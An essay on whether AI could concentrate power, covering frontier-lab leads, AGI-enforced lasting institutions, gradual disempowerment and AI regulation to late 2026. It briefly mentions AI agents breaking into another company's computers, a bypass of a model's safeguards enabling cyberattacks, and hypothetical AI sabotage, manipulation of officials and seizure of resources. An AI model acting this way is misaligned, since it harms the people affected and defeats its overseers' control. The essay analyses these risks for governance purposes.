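The third premise is that the gains stay inside one project. This is less likely to hold if anyone can download models almost as good as the leader's. If the best downloadable model were three months behind the best closed models available to the public, a country that lost access to the closed models could still use AI about as good as those models were three months earlier.

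That gap could overstate the leading project's lead, because the closest rival may be another closed lab that is only weeks behind. It could also understate the lead, because a comparison of public models leaves out those that companies haven't released. According to The Indian Express, METR's report covered three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and was still using only internally.

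If AI speeds up some labs much more than others, the gap between them will widen. Suppose two labs start level, and in a year one makes what would have been 1.9 years of progress at the old pace while the other makes 1.3. The slower lab would then need another 0.6/1.3 years, or about five and a half months, to reach where the faster one already was. Secrecy would help keep the gap open, for the reason Kokotajlo gave when revising his argument about technological leads. One of Anthropic's founders defended the cuts to METR's report partly because the details could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps even the model.

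The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, argues that even a small lead could become decisive during an intelligence explosion because growth would keep speeding up. Suppose an AI's capability is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months until capability would become infinite if nothing slowed its growth. A rival three months behind has a capability proportional to 1/(m + 3), so the leader is (m + 3)/m times as capable. The leader is 1.25 times as capable with twelve months left, 4 times with one month left, and about 31 times with three days left.

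Nothing really grows to infinity, and if the leader's progress levels off, a rival that stays three months behind will reach the same level three months later. The lead would then be decisive only if the leader used those three months to stop the rival. Sabotaging computers or manipulating officials might be fast enough. Building an army would take much longer, because even a superintelligence would have to start with existing factories.

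### Who could stop the project

A company has far less force than its own government, which can monitor it, threaten it and take it over. Forethought therefore considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, however, the political economist Andy Hall argues that a company whose AI could outthink regulators and shape public opinion might escape the usual ways of holding it to account.

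A government takeover of the leading AI company might also just change who dominates the world. If officials seized the company shortly before it developed superintelligence, they could use the technology to dominate the world themselves unless someone stopped them.

Rival states could try to demand access to the model by threatening war or restricting essential parts for making chips. But first they would have to know what was happening. KSL reports that METR found Anthropic's public August risk report understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, so a foreign government that relied on the public version would have been misinformed.

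Chip restrictions also work slowly. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could stop a project's suppliers from getting new machines. The chips already in the project's data centres would keep running. The restriction could be decisive if the project needed ten times as many chips to reach superintelligence, but it would come too late if the project needed only nine more months with the chips it had.

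A threat of war from a country with nuclear weapons would be hard to ignore. But carrying it out would be disastrous for that country too, so the project's leaders might not believe it. The premise that nobody intervenes is therefore weak for a private company that advances publicly over several years, but much stronger for a superpower's secret project that needs only a few months.

### How AGI could keep an arrangement in force

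Suppose a world government wanted to ban certain weapons permanently. Ordinary governments struggle to make such promises because leaders die and their successors change their minds. MacAskill and Finnveden and colleagues describe how AGI could remove this obstacle:

1. The government writes the ban and trains an AGI to understand it and pursue its enforcement.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the ban, for example by making all military and police robots obey it. The AGI settles disputes and prevents anyone from building robots that don't obey.
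3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so no local accident can destroy them all. Error correction keeps the copies identical.
4. As working AIs learn, their goals might change. The government therefore restarts the original AGI from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
5. The AGI watches for anyone who might become strong enough to overthrow it.

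Finnveden and colleagues add that the institution could put difficult questions to many AIs with slightly different experiences and follow the majority. If each AI had a 10% chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time with three AIs and 0.9% of the time with five. But if all the AIs misunderstood the ban in the same way, adding more of them would not correct the mistake.

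Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty without a world government. They would need a way to verify that every military AI on both sides obeyed the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how AI models work internally. Each side could then trust the other because neither could order its own forces to break the agreement, much as royal promises in England became believable because Parliament could withhold money.

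Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could probably eliminate almost all of its internal sources of drift. They are less sure of this than of its ability to preserve information, because nobody has yet solved alignment and they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change. New situations could also raise questions that the original rules don't answer. A very cautious institution could avoid some of these problems by banning any reasoning that might change its values, but that would end progress in philosophy.

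They argue that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. They don't estimate how likely those powers are to do so.

### Why sudden and permanent are separate claims

An arrangement of power could begin suddenly and still not last. A project might gain control of the world in a month and lose it five years later when its leaders turned against one another. An arrangement could also become permanent gradually, if countries began with a treaty on one weapon and spent fifty years adding to the rules their AIs enforced.

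MacAskill describes a way for temporary power to become permanent, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. To last indefinitely, it also has to make each stage safer. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving the first ten, which would take about 10,000 years, is only 35%, and the chance keeps falling towards zero. If the risk of losing power instead starts at 10% and halves at each stage, its chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

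People in power may have a reason to start this process even if they don't care about the distant future. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up technology and politics, people could face far more upheaval within their own lifetimes. Leaders who wanted to stay safe for forty years might need institutions much more stable than today's. Once they had built those institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

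The decisive event could also come long before AGI. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may already have shaped the very distant future. If the country wins the race to superintelligence and AGI then enforces its liberal values, that outcome will be partly due to the constitution the founders wrote in 1787.

### A singleton can form slowly

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and effectively control major matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic in which people pursue very different goals.

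An agency with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton suddenly, which is how the first AGI project would do it. But Bostrom also describes slower ways:

- All advanced societies might come to hold basically the same values. The shared values and the people who hold them would then count as one agency in his broad sense.
- A moral code might tell people to favour others who follow it. As in Granovetter's model, each new follower would give the rest a stronger reason to join, until everyone had.
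- Public support for a singleton might grow as problems that need worldwide cooperation, such as arms races, became more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Bostrom thinks it is more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the trend from small bands to chiefdoms, states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence about whether one project will take control within a few years of building AGI, because it has continued for thousands of years and would fit a slow merger of states just as well. The trend could also stop. Better surveillance would make a singleton easier to create, but better encryption could make a centralised one harder to create.

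A singleton does not have to be permanent either. Bostrom says only that it might be, if its security technology could prevent any internal challenge. He also warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live.

### A temporary arrangement among democracies

If the first AGI project might become a world government, its internal rules could matter as much as a constitution. Forethought argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic governments, with rules that expire after a set number of years, as Intelsat's did. The members could then design permanent rules with help from AGI. Forethought does not claim that such a project would be best overall.

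Several governments could restrain a member that became authoritarian. Forethought would leave authoritarian countries out of the coalition, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global body. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Members would promise outsiders large benefits and credible protection of their sovereignty to keep them from stealing the model or attacking the project.

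Voting shares would be weighted so that small countries did not get too much power. They would also be fixed in advance, because if votes followed population, a country could take over by creating billions of digital citizens. Forethought acknowledges that fixed shares can become unfair. If two members start with 60% and 40% of the people and votes, and the second later has 90% of the people, it will still have only 40% of the votes.

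A multilateral project could also make a world government more likely. A coalition that included every important chip supplier would be harder to stop, because nobody outside it could cut off its chips. It would be safer than a project controlled by one government if its members could restrain one another, but more dangerous if one of them took control of it.

The expiry date might not work either. The project's leaders could use a ten-year term to secure the next twenty, as MacAskill describes, and they would have AGI to help them. Members would need some way to stop the project if it refused to renegotiate. For example, each government could keep control of some of the data centres, and the AI could require approval from several governments before it changed its own rules. These protections would have to be in place before the project became strong enough to do without its members.

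Governments may also have little time to set any of this up. They would have to agree on members, votes and security, and would have only months to do so if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. A deliberate slowdown could give governments more time.

### Constraints that come before the capability

Hall reaches a similar conclusion about private companies. He argues that any constitution for an AI developer must be in place before the capability arrives, because it may be too late to impose one afterwards. Good leaders are not a substitute for a constitution, since their successors may not share their values. Frederick the Great of Prussia supported religious tolerance and press freedom, but nothing bound the kings who came after him to do the same.

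Hall's proposed outside board for Anthropic would have five to seven members, and its only job would be to prevent an AI dictatorship, whether by the company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal discussions. A board vote or an employee petition could trigger the 90-day delay in deploying a model.

A company that stops for 90 days could lose a three-month lead to a rival with no such board. Hall responds that a company could make its promise conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting similar limits, much like a treaty that takes effect only when enough states have joined. This arrangement would not bind a secret government project or a lab in a country that rejected the agreement.

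The contract would also have to cover internal use of models. Anthropic had not released the models that METR credited with speeding up the company's research. If "deployment" meant only public release, the company could use a model internally to build its successor, and the board would have no power to delay that use.

The contract would constrain the company only to the extent that someone could enforce it. A court can fine an ordinary company or hold its directors in contempt, but Hall fears that a company could grow too powerful for such penalties to work. He also admits that no outside body yet has the skill to evaluate the most advanced models, and that AI may develop faster than any board can. Acting early helps with both problems, because a board that started work now could hire experts and practise on weaker models while the company still had reason to fear a court.

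## The argument that AI shifts power step by step

An outside board can restrain an AI company only while the company has something to lose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Governments and companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI gradually takes over those roles, people could lose their influence even if no AI project ever gets far ahead of the others and every AI system does what its owner asks.

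### How being needed protects people

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people also have influence because they are needed, and that this influence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

In the economy, people mostly make things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their say over what companies produce. One feedback loop could start before the technology is ready. If students expected AI to do most translation, they would train for something else, and agencies would stop hiring beginners. Ten years later there would be few good translators left, so clients would have to use AI.

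Ideas have also depended on people to survive, so a cult that told all its members to starve would soon die out. But AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, which would let an idea survive while doing people much more harm. A mostly harmless example of a pattern spreading partly through AI began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a volatile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. By 2025, a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

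Governments need tax revenue and people to carry out their orders. States that live on oil income can partly ignore their citizens, because they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines replaced the officers and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would have less reason to share power. Citizens would then have less power to stop the next round of automation.

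Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

### From replaced workers to rewritten laws

We might expect a healthy government to correct an unhealthy economy. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence can also run the other way. An imaginary insurance industry shows how:

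1. One insurer replaces half of its claims staff with AI. Its competitors have to do the same or charge higher prices.
2. Money that used to pay wages now goes to the insurers' owners and to the AI companies that supply them.
3. The companies spend some of it on lobbying, donations and advertising. The former staff have less money to oppose them, and their union has lost members.
4. Legislators drop a bill that would have required a person to decide every claim.
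5. The insurers replace most of their remaining claims staff, and companies in other industries copy them. The extra profit pays for more lobbying.

Whether this loop levels off or keeps growing depends on its strength. Suppose that for every 100 jobs companies replace, they gain enough influence to loosen the rules and replace 50 more. Those lead to another 25, and so on, until the total levels off at 200. If every 100 led to another 110, the process would continue until it ran out of jobs or something else stopped it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links but do not measure their strength, so their argument is better evidence of the direction of change than of its extent.

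The obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. But pensioners in many democracies still have a great deal of political influence after they stop working. This suggests that votes can protect people who are no longer economically useful, at least while most of the people around them still work and expect to retire.

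### What the argument assumes about resistance

Kulveit and colleagues assume that even if people notice what is happening, those who resist will lose to competitors who don't. A company that keeps its human staff loses customers, and a country that limits AI falls behind its rivals. They also assume that resisters cannot rely on one institution to repair another, because similar pressures affect them all. If people protest as a last resort, a government with AI surveillance and automated forces might stop them before they become a threat.

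Proposals in "Gradual Disempowerment" include limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and faster ways for citizens to take part in government. The paper predicts that the limits will mostly be stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. It says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence, but argues that people can still intervene.

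People's ability to resist might also decline. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that one visible crisis after another could draw officials away from long-term work until nobody in government had the skill to challenge an AI's recommendations. In his simulation, the decline becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years without safeguards and within 25 to 35 years with them. These dates are weak evidence because the results of such a simulation depend on the feedback its designer builds into it.

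### Slow damage with a sudden end

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller harms that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

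Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made it hard for people to agree on facts, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents cuts off electricity to billions of people, and already unstable markets crash. Riots follow, and people are hard to calm because they no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

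The scenario is hard to place in Gerschewski's table because its cause is gradual but its result is sudden. The collapse happens on the night of the blackout, but earlier damage is most of the reason. Without that damage, the cyberattack would still have been terrible, but governments would probably have restored power and order. If the cyberattack had not happened, a different shock could have set off a similar collapse a few years later.

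Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but the same connections carried vaccines and medical supplies. The claim that nobody could recover is therefore the weakest part of her argument, and much less plausible than the idea that years of smaller harms would make a crisis worse.

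The two kinds of risk also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh would put advanced AI development under central international oversight, as with nuclear weapons, and have a network of sector regulators track how smaller harms combine. Tracking harms would not be enough to detect the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since the economy could be booming while it happens.

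### How an AI system's share of the work could grow

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, reduce one kind of feedback to an equation:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + ψs(t)

Here q(t) is the quality of an AI system in round t, s(t) is the share of tasks it does, and the constant ψ is how much it would improve in one round if it did all of them. The idea is that a system that does more of the work gives its developers more corrections and data to improve it with, which is a form of increasing returns.

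To use the equation, we also need a rule for how AI's share depends on quality. If managers assign tasks in proportion to quality, and people's quality stays at 6, AI's share is q/(q + 6), where q is AI's quality. In this example, q starts at 4 and ψ is 5.

| | AI's quality | AI's share of tasks | Improvement before the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 4.0 | 40% | 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 |
| **Round 1** | 6.0 | 50% | 5 × 0.50 = 2.5 |
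| **Round 2** | 8.5 | 59% | 5 × 0.59 = 2.9 |
| **Round 3** | 11.4 | 66% | |

AI starts out worse than people, but three rounds later it does about two thirds of the work. Its share rises by 10, 9 and then 7 percentage points, so no single round stands out as the turning point.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that people never improve. If they learned from the tasks they kept at the same rate as AI, their quality after one round would be 6 + 5 × 0.6 = 9, and AI's would be 6. AI's share would then be 6/15, or 40%, as it was at the start, and would stay there in every later round. If managers also assigned tasks in proportion to the square of quality, which favours the better worker more strongly, the feedback would favour people because they started ahead. AI's share would start at 31% and fall to 26% after one round.

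So the loop favours AI only if AI learns faster than people or gets ahead for some other reason. Both are plausible. AI companies also improve their models by using more computing power, and people, like the translation students, may stop learning a skill they expect to become useless.

AI can also take over tasks because it is cheaper, even when a person would do them better. In the rule Shu and Wei use, a system's appeal is its quality divided by its cost, plus a term for how well it fits the work around it. An AI with a quality of 4 and a cost of 1 scores 4 on the first part, while a person with a quality of 6 and a cost of 3 scores 2. The fit term grows with use, as a company redesigns its software around the AI, cuts staff and loses the ability to handle unusual cases by hand. Going back becomes more expensive each year, even if managers meant the arrangement to be temporary.

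Shu and Wei think managers will give up control in small steps that each look reasonable. They might first let an AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then handle exceptions. To keep people in charge, Shu and Wei would bar AI from making decisions that are very hard to reverse, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons or power grids, and expanding its own powers without outside approval. These limits don't require anyone to prove that the AI is always right. But they work only if organisations keep to them, and Shu and Wei expect competition to weaken them. They have not fitted their model to data from any industry, so it cannot show how long the loss of control might take.

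### Limits on how fast AI spreads

Institutions would have a much better chance of responding to a process that took forty years than to one that took four. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to come slowly. Their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a large language model, and companies then build products with it, such as a code editor. Early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factory owners, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around the new machines.

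In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a limit on the speed of development itself. Developers of self-driving cars have to test them in real traffic to learn from their failures. This takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, so companies, courts and governments have many chances to influence the result. They expect slow effects even if capabilities rise quickly, and said that a new breakthrough should not cast doubt on their view. They also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself, which looks too confident given METR's findings at Anthropic. Their main argument can still hold, because even with a better model, hospitals have to retrain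 their staff and governments have to change licensing laws.

They do not claim that institutions will use the extra time well. They cite air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the high cost of not modernising it. The slowness that keeps a government department from adopting AI could also keep it from regulating AI.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had clarified in *AI as Normal Technology* that their speed limits apply to effects on jobs and do not protect against misuse, because an attacker can cause harm without first reorganising a company. Against attacks, they recommend resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI out of circulation, since rival states can match the leading models within months. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary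 measures, such as restricting what AI companies can release. Neglecting this gradual work could therefore lead to sudden intervention, even if AI changes the economy slowly.

### What the adoption figures show

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and these firms employed 32% of workers. The researchers expected the share of firms using AI to reach 22% within six months. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

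These figures fit the slow account well. If adoption kept rising by four percentage points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI by about the start of 2030. The survey is almost a year old, though, and adoption could speed up as the models improve.

Adoption among very large firms in information, professional services and finance was less reassuring. It had already reached 50–60%, and a loop that runs through lobbying needs only a few rich companies. Employment also tended to fall at firms that built AI more deeply into their operations. This suggests that the 2% figure could understate what happens once companies go beyond using AI to help individual employees, though it doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, because a shrinking firm might adopt AI to save money.

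The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both slow adoption and strict speed limits. The survey gives this view some support, since employees used AI for their own tasks in 23% of firms, more than the share of firms that had adopted it as a business. People can evidently start using AI before their employer reorganises.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects instead that effects can arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. This seems right for gradual disempowerment. Electricity also spread slowly, but it never made decisions for a company or a ministry. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but it would not show that the feedback loops were harmless.

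### What early AI bodies could do with the time

How well governments use that time may depend on the first institutions they create. Stix argued in 2021 that early AI bodies would shape what governments could do later, and described several roles such a body could have, including coordinating the work of others. Whoever runs a coordinating body decides who may join and which projects to promote. This power can be easy to overlook because the body is not meant to have an agenda of its own. The best-funded projects are also likely to dominate whatever common approach emerges.

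Suppose ten countries set up an office to align their tests for AI models, and two of them supply most of the methods. When another country joins eight years later, companies will have built their procedures around those methods and won't want to change them. Deciding not to set up an office could also have lasting effects.

Stix also cites research suggesting that adding a new institution can be easier than changing or abolishing an old one. So a badly designed first office would not rule out a better second one, though the two might compete for staff and authority for years.

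Early governance bodies could help address gradual disempowerment by measuring it, even if they had no power to stop anything. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track, for example, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. Unless someone starts collecting this data now, people in 2035 will have trouble showing how much has changed.

### Conflict and the "social singularity"

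In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues from a sociological perspective that people are unlikely to put up with these scenarios. He says Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the risks, leave out negative feedback that would slow them down, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He blames this partly on their systems approach, which he thinks is bad at capturing conflict and people's ability to act together.

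Jedlička has historical reasons to doubt this. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. Screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or control over their lives.

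He also thinks people will react to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers wrongly think their bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, if a badly managed company lays off a thousand people and the public blames AI, the anger could lead to new laws even if AI had little to do with it.

Relationships with AI could divide people further, as some become attached to AI companions and defend them while others feel watched or controlled and push back. Countries may also diverge. The EU has a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide and permanent, the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

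His main proposal is to separate the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect advanced AI. This break could happen years before the technology arrives. The reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect how companies develop or deploy AI, or how governments control it, so protests or a delayed law would not be enough.

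Suppose most office workers become convinced that AI will replace them within two years. They stage a general strike, and a frightened government closes the largest data centres. The forecast would then have helped prevent what it predicted. But Jedlička allows that people might ignore the warnings and the technology might arrive anyway. Expectations could also speed AI up, for example if two rival governments each believed the other was about to build superintelligence.

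### How well the gradual accounts can answer

The claim that these accounts leave out resistance is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss it and explain why they expect it to fail. Kasirzadeh describes citizens who resist surveillance and governments that respond with more of it, and riots help bring about the collapse in her scenario. Conflict makes things worse in both cases, so it does not always act as negative feedback. Jedlička himself accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. But both gradual accounts have a real gap, because they give little attention to how resistance might succeed.

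His historical examples support only part of his case. The Luddites show that people fight back, but the machines spread anyway. Later labour movements won much more, including safer factories and stronger unions. They had leverage because employers needed their work and governments needed their taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that AI would remove this leverage.

Who is right may therefore depend on when a conflict occurs. In early 2026, few American firms had cut jobs because of AI, and governments still relied on human police and soldiers. A mass movement that formed then could achieve a great deal, but one that formed after companies had automated most work and governments had automated their security forces would have far less to bargain with. Each step towards automation might also seem too small to protest against, so people could wait too long.

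Differences between countries would help only if the more cautious ones could keep up. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have lost the most influence. That is a serious problem if military strength depends mainly on AI, but less so if cautious countries can trade with one another, defend themselves and still use AI for many tasks.

The social singularity is a useful idea but hard to test. Jedlička gives no date or probability and acknowledges that his framework is not a complete predictive model. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt interrupted them, so years of calm would be only weak evidence against his idea. To identify a social singularity, researchers would need evidence that people acted on what they expected AI to do, rather than on harm it had already done.

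## AI rules from ChatGPT to December 2026

In 2023, governments made AI rules mostly because of what they expected AI to do. ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, caused no disaster, but it showed millions of people how capable language models had become. Within a year, governments were holding a summit on AI's dangers. In 2026 they had an actual incident to respond to, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Enough time has passed since 2023 to see which of the early rules lasted. For 2026, we can see how fast people acted, but it is too early to tell how long the results will last.

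### What followed ChatGPT

China was the fastest to adopt binding rules. Its government published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. Companies that offer influential chatbots to the Chinese public must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Regulators could move quickly partly because they already had rules on recommendation algorithms and had issued rules on AI-generated media days before ChatGPT came out. China made labels on AI-generated content compulsory in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with a provision on AI took effect in January 2026.

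When ChatGPT was released, the European Union was already working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The proposal was built around particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so it suited general-purpose models badly, because people can use them for almost anything. Member states' governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT. They adopted a joint position with provisions on general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release, far too soon to have written them in response, but they left most of the detail for later. The European Parliament then pressed for specific duties, while in late 2023 France, Germany and Italy still wanted codes of conduct instead. The final law of 2024 requires developers to document their general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

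Without ChatGPT, the EU would probably still have regulated general-purpose AI, but later or more loosely. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine them from August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses, an older part of the Act, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028.

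Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley declaration, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and promised to cooperate, but they took on no specific duties. In Seoul six months later, 27 governments and the EU committed to developing shared risk thresholds for advanced models (Klovig Skelton, 2024).

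A count of summits alone would show steady growth, but their purpose changed. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), President Trump's science adviser recalled that Vice President Vance had used the 2025 summit in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation argued for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

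Britain and the United States also founded AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Neither began with legal power to demand access to models. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the names, and the institutes became Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still do technical work. The American centre leads an initiative on standards for AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*. The British institute helped to test the safeguards of a major Anthropic model before its launch in 2026.

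President Biden signed his main AI order in October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies training very large models to report their safety tests to the government. Because this duty depended on a presidential order, President Trump could end it by revoking the order, which he did in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The institutes lasted longer, although they had no power to compel anyone to do anything.

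California enacted rules for developers of advanced AI models on its second attempt. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models, and set up a working group instead. A year later he signed SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes as the first American law to regulate developers of the most advanced models. It requires companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. By February 2026 OpenAI was disputing a watchdog group's claim that it had broken the law (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026).

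So California had a binding law on advanced AI before the 2026 incident, without needing a disaster first. After the 2024 veto, the working group helped keep the subject under discussion until legislators could pass a narrower bill.

### June 2026: a voluntary review and a sudden ban

In the spring of 2026, AI companies released models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order in response, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process:

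1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

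Every step is voluntary for developers. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The White House had prepared the order in May and then shelved it. *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* (The Next Web) described the final version as substantially narrower than the draft Trump rejected on 21 May, but *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two nearly identical. In either case, the White House was planning to review advanced models two months before the public learned of OpenAI's incident in July.

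Lawyers thought the process could grow. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the classified tests and the review period significant institutional architecture, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the framework could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight. But outsiders had trouble judging the process because the framework was still not public. On 9 September, more than five weeks after the 60 days had run out, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it.

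On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department took the much more forceful step of telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around Fable's safeguards that would let people use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

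Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the directive was legally new. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in three advisory opinions since 2009 it had told companies that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. For the directive, it relied on a 2018 law on exports and on rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

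Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it wrote that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It added that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The ban lasted 18 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates its end to 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its own new model to vetted partners at the government's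 request.

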